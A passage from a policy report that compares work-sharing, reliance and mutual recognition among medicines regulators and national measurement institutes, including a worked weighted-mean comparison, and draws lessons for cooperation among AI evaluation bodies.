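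Judging a test takes fewer people than running one. Two or three specialists could read a sample of the records, repeat some of the cheaper runs and question the partner about the rest. However, they would need regular practice, which they could best get inside the partner's laboratory. The staff exchanges that Britain and Canada are exploring could therefore help the smaller partner more than another promise to share results. Visitors would also need security clearance for secret work on biological weapons, and a country outside the Five Eyes may struggle to get it for its staff.

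## Medicines regulators that split one assessment

Medicines regulators in the European Union have divided their assessments among countries since 1995. One or two national agencies study a new medicine in detail, and the others need only enough staff to check the result. The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain have a newer arrangement, the Access Consortium, in which each agency studies a different part of the application. Each consortium member still makes its own decision, whereas EU countries accept a common one.

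### One medicine in the EU system

Asciminib is a leukaemia drug whose active substance was new to regulators. Companies seek EU approval for such drugs through the centralised procedure, in which one application leads to one assessment and one authorisation for the whole European Economic Area, as *Unrealized potential of drug repositioning in Europe during COVID-19 and beyond* explains. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) manages the procedure, but scientists at the national agencies do most of the assessment.

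EMA's committee for human medicines has one member each from Iceland, Norway and every EU country, plus up to five co-opted experts. For each new medicine, one member becomes the rapporteur, who leads the assessment, and another usually becomes the co-rapporteur. Each has a team of assessors, mostly from the member's own national agency. EMA's template *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2022) shows the early deadlines. The teams report by day 80, and the committee agrees on a list of questions for the company by day 120.

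The other countries check this work. When the Netherlands has neither role, its regulator still evaluates the drug and the rapporteurs' reports before the committee discusses them, according to *Assessing the credibility of a drug’s effects*. The assessment typically takes three rounds and about a year. The committee tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. In 2011 a recommendation needed at least 17 votes, according to *Current european regulatory perspectives on insulin analogues*. The European Commission then grants the authorisation.

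A company that disagrees with the committee's opinion can ask for a re-examination. The committee must then appoint a different rapporteur, who has at most 60 days. The rules protect companies from a mistaken refusal better than they protect patients from a mistaken approval, because when a safety concern leads to a formal review of an approved medicine, the rapporteur who already follows that medicine has priority for the job. That rapporteur knows the file best but may have to admit an earlier mistake.

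### How agencies get the work and the money

Committee members volunteer for each medicine, and the committee's chair chooses among them. EMA's guidance on appointing rapporteurs (2025) lists the criteria: the team's scientific competence, its experience with similar applications, its record of delivering on time, and its agency's quality controls. The chair considers an even distribution of work only when the competing teams are about equally good. A small agency can therefore lose assignments because it lacks experience, and so never gain that experience.

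In principle, neither rapporteur should have coordinated EMA's earlier scientific advice to the company about the same product. An exception is possible for one of the two if nobody else is as well qualified. AI evaluators face a similar conflict when they help a developer improve its safeguards and then test the result.

Countries have never shared this work evenly. Before Brexit, Britain was the lead or co-lead for one in four of the more than 900 medicines approved through this procedure, according to Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator Has Key Role in One in Four EU-Wide Approvals*. Thirty countries took part and most medicines had two leads, so Britain's share was nearly four times the roughly one in fifteen that an even split would have given it.

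Population doesn't fully explain how much of the work each country does. Denmark has about six million people, but it took 14 assignments for human medicines in 2024, or 6% of the total, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Centralised authorisation procedure 2024*. An even split among 29 countries would have given it between 3% and 4%. The Danish agency seeks this work to have the greatest possible influence on decisions about new medicines.

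The applicant also pays EMA a fee, and EMA passes part of it to the agencies that do the assessment, under a 2024 EU regulation. An agency that hires more heart specialists may therefore recover some of the cost by assessing more heart drugs.

### Teams from several countries

A small agency may have excellent toxicologists but nobody who can judge a large clinical trial, so it can't assess a whole application alone. EMA therefore lets several agencies form a multinational assessment team. EMA's *Multinational assessment teams* (2025) traces the idea to a group of nine countries around the Baltic and further north, including Estonia, Iceland and Poland. EMA later opened it to all member states and made it a formal scheme in 2015.

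One agency leads the team and remains responsible for the quality of the whole report. The agencies agree on who does what and how to split the money, and EMA pays each of them directly. They must settle any dispute over the shares themselves.

When a company applies to use an approved medicine for another disease, a fixed formula divides the payment among the agencies. The lead agency gets 10%, and the agencies whose parts of the file contain new data split the other 90% in proportion to their shares. Suppose one agency has a share of 25 for manufacturing quality, a second has 25 for animal and laboratory studies, and a third has 50 for clinical trials. The company submits new laboratory and clinical data but nothing on manufacturing. From a hypothetical payment of €100,000, the lead would get €10,000, the first agency nothing, the second €30,000 and the third €60,000.

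By about 2016, agencies from all but two member states had joined these teams, but the teams had handled only about 10% of the new applications submitted in 2015, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States Into New*. That figure is old, and EMA still strongly encourages agencies to form such teams. The arrangement would suit AI evaluation bodies. In the Network's July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks and marked the Swahili answers, apparently at its own expense. Under rules like EMA's, it would have received an agreed share of a fee.

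### One medicine in the Access Consortium

Asciminib was also one of the first two medicines that all five members of the Access Consortium reviewed together, according to International Pharma's *CPHI Milan newsletter*. The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland founded the consortium in 2007 and tried out work-sharing in 2018. Britain's regulator joined in October 2020, as Britain was leaving the EU system.

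Under the Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021), a company notifies the agencies at least three months before it applies. It then sends each of them an application in five modules. Module 1 contains local paperwork and differs by country. Modules 2 to 5 should be identical everywhere and cover, in order, summaries, manufacturing and quality, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical trials. If three agencies take part, each might review one of the last three modules.

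The standard timetable begins when the agencies accept the application:

1. Each agency assesses its own module and drafts questions (90 days).
2. The other agencies review that assessment and add questions (25 days), and all of them agree on a single list (5 days).
3. The company answers (30 or 60 days).
4. The agencies assess the answers (25 days), review one another's conclusions (15 days) and finish their reports (5 days).
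5. If anything is still unclear, the company gets 15 days for a second set of answers, and the agencies get 15 days to assess them.

The shared work therefore takes at most 225 to 255 days. Each agency then consults its own advisers, settles the wording of the label and makes its own decision. A refusal in Canada has no effect on the decision in Singapore. If the agencies can't agree about a serious problem in the data, any of them can ask for more information and investigate further.

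The EU system involves more checking, because two teams report on each new medicine, while in the consortium only one agency assesses each module in depth. The other agencies get 25 days to review work that took the first agency 90, and they start from its draft, so they may well overlook the same things. The consortium's members are medium-sized regulators that want to save staff time, so an arrangement that needs less of it is a reasonable choice for them.

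### Results of the consortium

Published counts of the consortium's approvals conflict. *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* (Geraci, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 approved applications for new substances by June 2023. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports 60 new substances by the end of 2023. The consortium is very unlikely to have approved 35 more in six months, since Switzerland approved only four this way in all of 2023. The higher figure probably counts a medicine once for every country that approved it.

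The scheme has grown since then, at least in Switzerland. Eight of the 40 medicines with new substances that Switzerland approved in 2025 were assessed through the consortium, according to Swissmedic's *Authorisations of human medicinal products with a new active substance* (2026). They took a median of 395 days, compared with 480 under the ordinary Swiss procedure. A year earlier, the median for five consortium medicines was 328 days, so a few slow cases can change these figures a lot.

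The table uses figures that Skerritt and colleagues took from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research organisation in London. It compares medicines reviewed through the consortium in 2019–2023 with other medicines. The first column of figures shows how much sooner companies applied to each agency after applying to the first regulator, usually the American one.

| Agency's country | Company applied sooner by (median) | Review shorter by |
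|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days | 27 days |
| Canada | 272 days | 5 days |
| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days |

Patients got these medicines sooner mainly because companies applied sooner. Regulators in medium-sized countries often wait a year or more for an application, and a joint procedure makes their combined market more attractive. But companies choose which medicines to submit through the consortium, and they probably choose those they already want to sell everywhere quickly, so the scheme may explain only part of the improvement.

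Trade associations surveyed 108 local branches of drug companies in 2022, and Geraci and colleagues found that 67 had never used the procedure. Of these, 26 worried that the agencies would reach different decisions, and 25 thought the process was too complicated. Of the 41 that had used it, 25 said the review was shorter than a national one, but 14 said the agencies had missed agreed dates.

These studies measure speed and satisfaction. They don't test whether a divided assessment finds as many dangerous side effects as a complete one, which matters more for a comparison with AI evaluation. Skerritt and colleagues also write that work-sharing was too slow for medicines and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the consortium's members exchanged information instead. Speed would be a problem for AI evaluators too, because they often have less time than work-sharing takes. The American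 voluntary process gives the government 30 days with a model before its wider release, and the consortium allows three times as long for the first reading alone. AI evaluation bodies would therefore have to agree on who would do which part before they knew which model was coming.

Project Orbis, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began in May 2019, avoids some of the delay by letting one large agency lead. It covers promising cancer drugs and has seven partner countries, including all five consortium members. By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 medicines through it. Partners can join the FDA's review meetings, but in the most common version they typically receive the application only after the FDA has approved the drug. This version is closer to reliance, which the World Health Organization promotes among smaller regulators. The FDA also decides which drugs qualify, and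 the scheme could hardly continue without it.

### When Britain left the EU system

On 29 March 2017 Britain formally notified the EU that it would leave. The EU system was about to lose the British agency, which led or co-led the work on a quarter of its medicines. Pink Sheet's *Brexit Already Affecting UK Regulator's Role In Marketing Authorizations* (2017) reported that by October Britain was close to losing the right to lead assessments of new applications. In December 2017 EMA's board approved a plan to reassign the medicines Britain already handled, and EMA finished reassigning them on 4 April 2018. The new rapporteurs were due to take full responsibility on 30 March 2019.

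EMA's *Redistribution of UK's portfolio of centrally authorised products* reports that more than 370 medicines for people and animals got new rapporteurs or co-rapporteurs. According to EMA's *Redistribution of the UK centrally authorised product portfolio* (2018), Britain's rapporteur roles for human medicines went to the co-rapporteur's agency, since it already knew the medicine, and Britain's co-rapporteur roles went to the agency that had peer-reviewed the original assessment.

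No agency could receive more than 10 medicines by the first method or 15 by the second. EMA gave the rest to agencies with experience of similar drugs and offered any still unassigned to all members. Generic medicines went to newer members that had asked for more of this work, because generics need little attention once they are on the market. EMA also sent the successors an information package on each medicine.

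This is encouraging evidence that a shared system can keep working after losing its busiest member, but the task was easier than it looks. The 370 medicines were already authorised, so the successors had to monitor them and assess changes rather than carry out the initial assessments, and they had two years' warning. EMA wrote its accounts in 2018, before the handover, so they don't show how well the successors did the work.

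Britain's regulator lost work and income too. In the financial year 2018–19, it received one assignment for a new EU application, as a co-rapporteur, and that assignment later went to another country. Taylor (2019) reported in *EU Regulatory Roundup* that the regulator's income from outside customers fell by £5.7 million, or 5.6%, and that the government gave it an extra £6 million. The regulator has worked independently since the start of 2021. That year Britain approved 35 novel medicines and the EU 40, according to Imperial College London. Five of the medicines the EU approved had not yet reached Britain, and two of the companies concerned said they had waited for EU approval before applying in Britain.

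The Network had none of these safeguards when the White House asked American companies to withhold models from the British institute in September 2026. It had no two-year notice and no second body that had studied Claude Mythos 5.1 and could take over. A reserve team could take over more easily if it saw the test and its records while the first body was still working.

### The dossier, the legal duty and the fee

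Medicines regulators can split an assessment because the company gives them all the same file. Sending a copy to a fifth agency takes little work, and each agency knows where in the file to find the clinical trials. But some members of the consortium require much more manufacturing data than others, and Skerritt and colleagues say that this leads some companies to avoid the consortium or apply to only some of its members.

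AI developers have no equivalent standard file that they give to every evaluation body. Such a file would also contain less of what evaluators need. Medicines regulators mostly examine trials that the company has already run, whereas AI evaluators usually run the tests themselves and so need the model. But developers already run many tests before a release. If they put the full records into a common format, one body could check the hacking tests and another the biology tests, even if neither had access to the model. These records would be weaker evidence than independent testing, because the developer would have chosen what to test.

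Drug companies have to supply the file because they can't legally sell a new medicine without an authorisation. Work-sharing can therefore be voluntary, as it is in the consortium, since a company that refuses still has to satisfy each country separately. AI evaluators can't compel developers in this way, because developers don't need official approval before a release, even in the EU.

AI evaluation bodies also rely on government budgets instead of fees, so a small institute that takes over part of a partner's work has to pay for it from its own funds. Charging developers fees could cover the cost, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's money might hesitate to criticise that developer's model. The EU system reduces this danger because the company pays EMA and the committee's chair appoints the rapporteur, so the company can't take its money to a more lenient agency.

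## Small medicines regulators that rely on larger ones

Every member of the Access Consortium has the staff to assess a large part of a new medicine. Many other regulators don't, so they have to use work others have already done. The World Health Organization (WHO) has written rules for how regulators can do this while keeping control of their own decisions.

### Reliance and recognition

In its 2021 guidance, WHO treats work-sharing as a form of mutual reliance. It treats recognition as a more formal kind of reliance, in which one authority accepts another's decision without further assessment. Recognition usually needs a binding legal basis and evidence that the other authority's requirements are strict enough.

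Recognition, like reliance, can be one-way. Mutual recognition takes much longer to arrange, because each side has to examine the other's system and show that the two are equivalent.

An authority that relies on another remains responsible for its own decision. If Zambia approves a drug based on a European report that turns out to be wrong, Zambia's regulator is accountable for the approval. It therefore has good reason to read the report carefully, but it may not have enough staff to do so.

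The authority can choose how much to check. At a minimum, it confirms that the product is the same one the first authority assessed. It can also ask whether the conclusions hold in its own country, or reassess some of the data.

### How WHO grades regulators

A small regulator also has to know whose work it can trust. WHO assesses national regulators in nine areas, including inspections and safety monitoring, and gives each regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4. According to Sathguru's *Africa's Regulatory Transformation* (2026), level 1 means that only some elements of a regulatory system exist, level 2 that the system performs essential functions only in part, level 3 that it is stable and works well, and level 4 that it is advanced and continually improving.

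At the end of 2025, 19 countries were at level 3 or 4, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026 (WHO, 2026). Countries can't assume they will keep their grade. WHO reassessed South Africa's vaccine regulation and confirmed its level 3 in August 2026, four years after first awarding it, according to the country's regulator, SAHPRA (2026).

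WHO also publishes a list of authorities that others may rely on. To become a WHO Listed Authority, a regulator must pass the same examination and a further review of its performance. WHO lists each authority only for the scope it applied for, so a regulator could qualify for some functions and not others (WHO, 2025). By the end of 2025, the list had 41 authorities in 38 countries. Indonesia's regulator was the first from a middle-income country to qualify as a standalone agency, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation*.

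The list replaced an older category, "stringent regulatory authorities", which depended on a regulator's links to an international council as of October 2015. A regulator that improved after that date couldn't join. The new list is fairer, but it costs more to run because someone has to examine the regulators. In 2025, amid cuts in foreign aid, the WHO department responsible lost 35 experienced staff.

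AI evaluation bodies have no comparable grades. A government's membership of the Network does not show that its institute can run a particular test well.

### One drug through the collaborative procedure

Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, is a long-acting drug that prevents HIV infection. Zambia and Zimbabwe approved it in November 2025 through WHO's collaborative registration procedure. They used the version of the procedure for products that a trusted regulator has approved. Another version covers products that WHO itself has checked, or "prequalified".

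Under WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), the company does most of the organising. It obtains the first regulator's assessment and inspection reports, including commercially sensitive details that the public versions omit, and passes them to the small authority, which promises to keep them confidential. The company also declares that the product is the same and allows the two regulators to discuss it freely. For a new drug, it normally sends summaries of the laboratory and clinical studies, and the authority can ask for the full data.

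The small authority has 30 days to decide whether to use the procedure. It checks that the medicine has the same formula and specifications as the one the first regulator assessed, and comes from the same factory, down to the production block. WHO advises it to assess only what depends on local use, such as the label or how well the drug keeps in the local climate, and to adopt the first regulator's conclusions on the rest. The authority may check more. It should decide on the medicine within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions.

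Zambia approved lenacapavir in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18, according to allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time*. The journalist Michael Gwarisa reported that Zimbabwe's regulator took 23 days from the application on 29 October, which is the same period with weekends included.

These were exceptionally fast decisions on a drug that health officials badly wanted. For diagnostic tests, the average across 38 registrations was a more ordinary 71 days, according to WHO slides. Countries made 198 registrations of all kinds through the procedure in 2025, bringing the total to 1,712.

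After approval, the company must tell the small authority if the first regulator suspends the drug or finds that a factory has broken the rules. The company must also submit relevant changes to the product, normally within 30 days of the first regulator approving them. WHO deliberately kept the first regulator's role small to save that regulator time. But the small authority may therefore first hear of a serious problem from the company, which has the most to lose. A direct warning from the first regulator would be safer.

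A small AI evaluation body could work in much the same way. If Britain sent it the full records of a test, it could check that the model on sale in its own country was the one Britain had tested, and then run its own tests in local languages. The first check would be harder than with a drug, because a developer can change a model's filters overnight.

### ZaZiBoNa

Reliance helps only if a trusted authority has already assessed the product. To assess other products, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a work-sharing scheme called ZaZiBoNa in 2013. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) found that 95% of the 289 products the scheme had considered by October 2019 were generics.

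A company sends the same application to every country where it wants to sell the medicine, including at least two active members, and pays each one's usual fee. A coordinator seconded from Zimbabwe's regulator assigns one country to review the application and a second to review it again, much like the EU's rapporteurs. WHO checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from the active members then discuss the reports at a quarterly meeting and make a recommendation, usually after two rounds of questions, but each country makes its own decision.

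The host country pays for each meeting, manufacturers pay for factory inspections, and donors have paid for much of the training. Countries could join quickly because they kept their fees and their right to decide.

To be an active member of the scheme, a country needs a law on registering medicines and staff who can assess applications or inspect factories. Nine countries qualify. The other seven don't contribute assessments, but they can use the reports to approve medicines they haven't reviewed, and their staff can attend training.

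The active members also differ greatly in size. The table shows how many staff each had in 2021, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022).

| Country | All staff | Assessors | Assessors working on ZaZiBoNa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 93 | 9 | 9 |
| DR Congo | 300 | 75 | 4 |
| Malawi | 53 | 8 | 4 |
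| Mozambique | 87 | 9 | 5 |
| Namibia | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| South Africa | 237 | 33 | 12 |
| Tanzania | 290 | 59 | 20 |
| Zambia | 120 | 18 | 14 |
| Zimbabwe | 135 | 20 | 20 |

A regulator's size doesn't explain how much of the shared work it does. The Democratic Republic of Congo assigned 4 of its 75 assessors to this work, while Zimbabwe assigned all 20 of its own. Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe together provided 54 of the 94 assessors. Five of the nine regulators named an unequal workload as a problem.

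By October 2019 the scheme had finished with 203 products. It recommended 56% of them and rejected 20%. Companies withdrew the rest. By the end of 2025 it had recommended 211 products, including 12 that year.

### Delays after the recommendation

ZaZiBoNa aims to make a recommendation within nine months. For the 333 applications assessed by December 2021, the median time was 12 months. This doesn't include the time companies then wait for each country's decision, so it isn't directly comparable to the more than 650 days that some member countries took to approve medicines by themselves in 2020.

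Countries are supposed to decide within 90 days, but some have sent the agreed questions to companies late or not at all, and national expert committees meet at different intervals. Companies add to the delay too. Most of the nine regulators said that applicants missed deadlines and didn't send identical files to every country. Only two thought that ZaZiBoNa led to faster approvals.

Drug companies are unhappy too. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (Miletic, Adam and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 12 companies about African joint procedures. None of those that answered on ZaZiBoNa had received its report on time. The researchers work for drug companies and their trade association, and the sample is tiny, but the regulators' answers point the same way. In a similar East African scheme, 83% of respondents said that Tanzania issued its national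 approval on time, while none said so of Kenya. The same regional recommendation can therefore lead to approval on time in one country and late approval in another.

Eight of the nine ZaZiBoNa regulators wanted a central unit to receive applications, assign the work and divide the fees. All nine thought a regional medicines authority would be best, if the law allowed it. AI evaluation bodies could face the same problem if they agreed on a joint finding and then left ten governments to decide separately how to respond.

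### The EU and US agreement on factory inspections

Well-funded regulators also use each other's work. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, notes that WHO's guidance gives the example of the agreement between the EU and the United States on inspecting medicine factories. Without an agreement, both sides could send inspectors to check much the same things at a factory in Ireland that supplies both markets.

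The EU and the United States signed a first agreement in 1998 but never fully carried out the part on medicine factories. They began a new effort in May 2014. The EU took about three years to examine the American inspectorate and accepted it in June 2017. The FDA took just over five years, until July 2019, because it had to judge the inspectorates of 28 countries. The new arrangement started in November 2017 with eight European countries, and others joined as the FDA accepted them.

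The agreement covers only inspections. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine, and can inspect a factory if it sees a reason to. The two sides left out human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and postponed decisions on veterinary medicines, human vaccines and medicines made from plasma.

Two of the world's strongest regulatory systems thus needed years to accept one narrow kind of result from each other. If the Network's ten members had to examine each other in pairs before accepting such results, they would need 45 mutual examinations. A common examiner, as WHO is for medicines regulators, would need to examine only ten bodies.

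### Local conditions and missing reports

A foreign assessment may not fit the country that relies on it. Storerooms may be hotter there, and patients may have other diseases or take other medicines. WHO says the small authority should check these points itself and the company should supply evidence where the differences matter.

This is sensible, but the extra evidence can cost more than a small market is worth. Namibia, for example, requires studies of how well a drug keeps under the country's climate classification. A supplier interviewed for *Factors contributing to human and veterinary medicine shortages in developing countries* said that many companies decide not to bother because the population is so small. Countries can avoid some of this cost by taking part in the first assessment. According to SAHPRA (2025), South Africa reviewed lenacapavir with the European Medicines Agency through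 an EU procedure for medicines used outside the EU.

A regulator also can't judge an assessment that it isn't allowed to read. WHO calls the lack of complete reports a major barrier and urges regulators to publish them. The collaborative procedure avoids this problem by having the company supply the confidential version, which the company does because it wants the approval. An AI developer whose model is already on sale in a country has much less reason to give that country's evaluators an unflattering report, so those evaluators would need to get it from the body that did the test.

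### Dependence

Some governments fear that reliance will weaken their control over decisions, according to APACMed (2026), a trade body for medical technology companies. WHO answers that reliance "does not imply dependence", because each authority keeps its independence and should use reliance to build its own skills. That is correct in law, but in practice an authority that never does a full assessment may lose the ability to do one, or never gain it.

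The evidence from southern Africa is fairly encouraging. All nine active regulators said that ZaZiBoNa had improved their ability to assess medicines, and three of them, in South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, had reached level 3 by the end of 2025. But the regulators were judging their own progress, and WHO and others were training them at the same time, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to ZaZiBoNa. Its members also share the assessment work, which probably teaches them more than reading a finished report.

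Results from simple reliance are harder to interpret. The 1,712 registrations show that countries use the collaborative procedure, but not whether their regulators have become more capable. APACMed complains that reliance programmes sometimes measure success by "vanity metrics" such as the number of agreements, when they should also check whether institutions have become stronger.

WHO does offer some practical training. Ten assessors from an African pool now work on WHO's own prequalification assessments.

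### Copied errors

Lenacapavir also shows how many decisions can rest on one assessment. WHO prequalified the drug in 36 days based on the European agency's opinion, according to WHO's *First lenacapavirs prequalified* (2025). South Africa had worked with the European agency, and Eswatini and Lesotho use South Africa's approval in place of a full review, according to *Lenacapavir Regulatory Approvals* (2026) by AVAC, which campaigns for HIV prevention. A mistake in the European assessment could therefore have affected all of these decisions. AVAC counted 18 approvals by July 2026, but far fewer than 18 teams had examined the full evidence independently.

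A separate examination can prevent serious harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence, although it was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. By contrast, aviation regulators in other countries accepted American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, which proved unsafe.

A regulator with eight assessors can't examine every new drug as thoroughly as the FDA can. If it tried, it would probably do a shallow review or keep patients waiting for years. Relying on a larger regulator may well lead to fewer mistakes overall, even though the two regulators will share the mistakes that remain. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment where possible, not on the decision of a regulator that itself relied on another. This at least lets the small regulator see the first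 regulator's reasoning and doubts.

Regulators can also catch a shared mistake after approval by collecting reports of side effects. WHO's global database received about 3.2 million reports in 2025, but only 82,059, or 2.6%, came from its African region. A side effect that mainly harms African patients could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. WHO suggests that authorities use some of the time they save by relying on other regulators to do this monitoring, which no foreign regulator can do for them.

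## How national measurement institutes prove their results agree

National measurement institutes keep their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and temperature. A factory can trust its scale because it was calibrated against a more accurate one, in a chain that leads up to the national standard. A medicines regulator that relies on another mostly has to judge its partner's staff and procedures. Measurement institutes can also check each other's results directly, by measuring the same object and comparing the numbers. The American institute, NIST, also houses the country's AI evaluation body.

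In October 1999 the directors of 38 national institutes and two international organisations agreed to recognise one another's standards and certificates. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up their agreement, the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental organisation, coordinates it.

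Before 1999, large trading nations had an advantage in getting their calibrations accepted abroad. Henson (2015) recalls in *The CIPM MRA* that many American regulators accepted instruments only if NIST had calibrated them, even when the manufacturer was abroad. From the early 1980s, the major trading nations avoided this requirement by making bilateral agreements with NIST. Smaller countries risked being left out because they traded too little for an agreement with them to be a priority. Separate agreements between every pair of countries would also have been too numerous to manage.

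### From one object to a list of capabilities

In a key comparison, institutes measure the same object, such as a weight or a thermometer. Specialist committees, each responsible for a field such as temperature or electricity, choose comparisons that test the field's main techniques. One institute, the pilot, writes the protocol and usually supplies the object. The object often travels from one laboratory to the next, normally for a total of no more than 18 months.

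Under BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), each institute reports its result within six weeks of finishing its measurements, along with the uncertainty and an account of its sources. The pilot institute, which coordinates the comparison, leaves out any result submitted without an uncertainty. Institutes don't have to produce their standards in the same way, since the aim is to compare what each laboratory can do by its own methods. Agreement between institutes is stronger evidence when they used different methods.

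The pilot institute combines the results into a reference value, and BIPM publishes each institute's deviation from it. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) defines an institute's "degree of equivalence" as this deviation and its uncertainty.

Each institute also needs a quality system, because a good result in one comparison doesn't show that a laboratory works carefully all year. The system consists of documented procedures for running and checking measurements, and experts from other institutes review it. The institute then lists the measurements it offers to customers, with a range and an uncertainty for each. Experts from its own region check these claims, and experts from at least one other region check them again before BIPM adds them to a public database.

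Other institutes recognise a certificate only if it falls within a listed capability, so a country's certificates can be recognised for thermometers but not for gas meters. The protocol for a comparison should state in advance which capabilities a good result would support, which BIPM calls "how far the light shines". Similarly, agreement on simple hacking puzzles would do little to support an AI body's claim that it can test for biological weapons.

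The arrangement is not a treaty and has no legal force. Each institute remains fully responsible for its own measurements, and its signature doesn't necessarily commit its country's regulators. An institute that wants to leave gives BIPM's director six months' notice, and the director must tell the other institutes within a month.

### Calculating a deviation

*Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002) sets out a way to calculate the reference value and the deviations. Institute i reports a value x_i with a standard uncertainty u_i. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the true value should lie within u_i of x_i about two times in three.

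The reference value is a weighted mean, in which more precise results count for more:

x_ref = Σ(x_i / u_i²) / Σ(1 / u_i²)

Its own uncertainty, u_ref, comes from:

1 / u_ref² = Σ(1 / u_i²)

The institute's deviation, and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation, are then:

d_i = x_i − x_ref

U(d_i) = 2√(u_i² − u_ref²)

The factor of 2 gives a range that should cover about 95% of cases. The formula subtracts u_ref² because the institute's own result is part of the reference value and pulls that value toward it.

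Suppose three AI evaluation bodies run the same model on the same kind of hacking task and report success rates of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.31. The weighted mean is about 0.408, with a standard uncertainty of 0.022.

| Body | Success rate | Standard uncertainty | Share of the weight | Deviation d | Expanded uncertainty U(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.03 | 52% | +0.012 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.04 | 29% | +0.042 | 0.067 |
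| C | 0.31 | 0.05 | 19% | −0.098 | 0.090 |

If chance were the only source of uncertainty, these figures would correspond to about 270 attempts by A, 155 by B and 85 by C. The deviations of A and B are well within their expanded uncertainties. C's deviation of −0.098 is slightly larger in magnitude than its expanded uncertainty of 0.090, so its result is discrepant.

The evidence against C isn't overwhelming. Bich and colleagues first test whether the results as a whole are more scattered than expected from their uncertainties. They square each deviation, divide it by the square of that body's standard uncertainty, and add up the results. The total here is 5.10, below the 5.99 it would have to exceed to fail the test for three bodies. C's result is also compatible with A's when we compare only those two, though not with B's. Even if every laboratory works perfectly, about 5% of results will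 exceed their limits by chance. With ten bodies, that averages about one false alarm in every two comparisons.

The formulas assume that each institute measures independently. AI evaluators could easily break this assumption. If all three bodies used the same judge model, and it wrongly passed five extra attempts in every hundred, their scores would rise to 0.47, 0.50 and 0.36, and the reference value would also rise by 0.05. The deviations would not change, so the comparison could not reveal the mistake.

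A weighted mean also gives great influence to anyone who reports a very small uncertainty. If a rich fourth body made 10,000 attempts and reported an uncertainty of 0.005, it would have about 95% of the weight, even if it had missed a fault in its software. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry advises against letting one result dominate in this way, and its guide (CCT, 2026) recommends methods that limit the influence of unusually small uncertainties. CCRI(II) (2013), a radioactivity committee, chose another kind of weighted mean that can increase the reported uncertainties when results conflict. Bich and colleagues suggest using the median if the results are inconsistent and nobody can correct them.

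### What happens to the institute that deviates

If C were a measurement institute, the pilot would first ask it to check its result for numerical errors, without telling it the size or direction of the apparent anomaly, so that C couldn't adjust its answer to match the others. If C found no error, the result would stand.

C could withdraw the result only for a reason unrelated to its own performance, such as a fault in the object. The equivalent in an AI test might be a puzzle that nobody could solve because a file was missing. C could also ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant.

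If a significant deviation persisted, C would have to withdraw the affected capability or state a larger uncertainty for it. In the example, C's result would have been consistent with the others if C had stated a standard uncertainty of 0.06 instead of 0.05. A government could still use C's tests, but it would know to allow a wider margin.

When a result conflicts with a capability that an institute has listed, the institute's regional organisation has 90 days to submit a plan for correcting the problem. If the plan hasn't worked within six months of the problem's discovery, BIPM hides the capability from database users until the institute can show that it has fixed the problem. Henson notes that some capabilities stayed hidden for long periods before the members adopted formal procedures for restoring or deleting them.

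These rules handle mistakes better than most arrangements among medicines regulators. Everyone can see when an institute's result deviates, and the institute can lose recognition for that one measurement and keep it for the rest. Partners therefore don't have to choose between ignoring an error and expelling a member, a choice that could be very awkward for a network of ten governments.

### How small institutes take part

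Global key comparisons are normally for the most experienced laboratories. If a single object has to travel between laboratories, the organisers typically limit each region to three institutes. The others can join a comparison run by their regional organisation, and at least two institutes should ideally take part in both.

These shared participants link the two sets of results. Suppose a linking institute measured a weight at 2 micrograms above the global reference value, and a smaller institute's result in the regional comparison is 3 micrograms above the linking institute's. The smaller institute is then about 5 micrograms above the global reference value, although it never took part in the global comparison. The link adds uncertainty, which a second linking institute helps reduce, but the deviation has the same official status as one from the global comparison. In November 2026 BIPM published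 a comparison between Italy and Portugal of instruments for measuring density, linked to a global comparison in this way.

A small institute can also claim only a few capabilities. Uzbekistan added two in November 2026, both for measuring frequency. Canada has designated a company, TransCanada Calibrations, solely for measuring the flow of pressurised natural gas, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants*. An AI body could likewise claim a single capability, such as marking Swahili answers about payment fraud, so that its partners would know which of its results they could use.

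Institutes new to a measurement can take part in a comparison as a "pilot study". Their results don't affect the reference value, and BIPM doesn't publish their names in its database. A similar arrangement would suit a new AI evaluation body, because it could find out that its scores were wrong without embarrassing its government.

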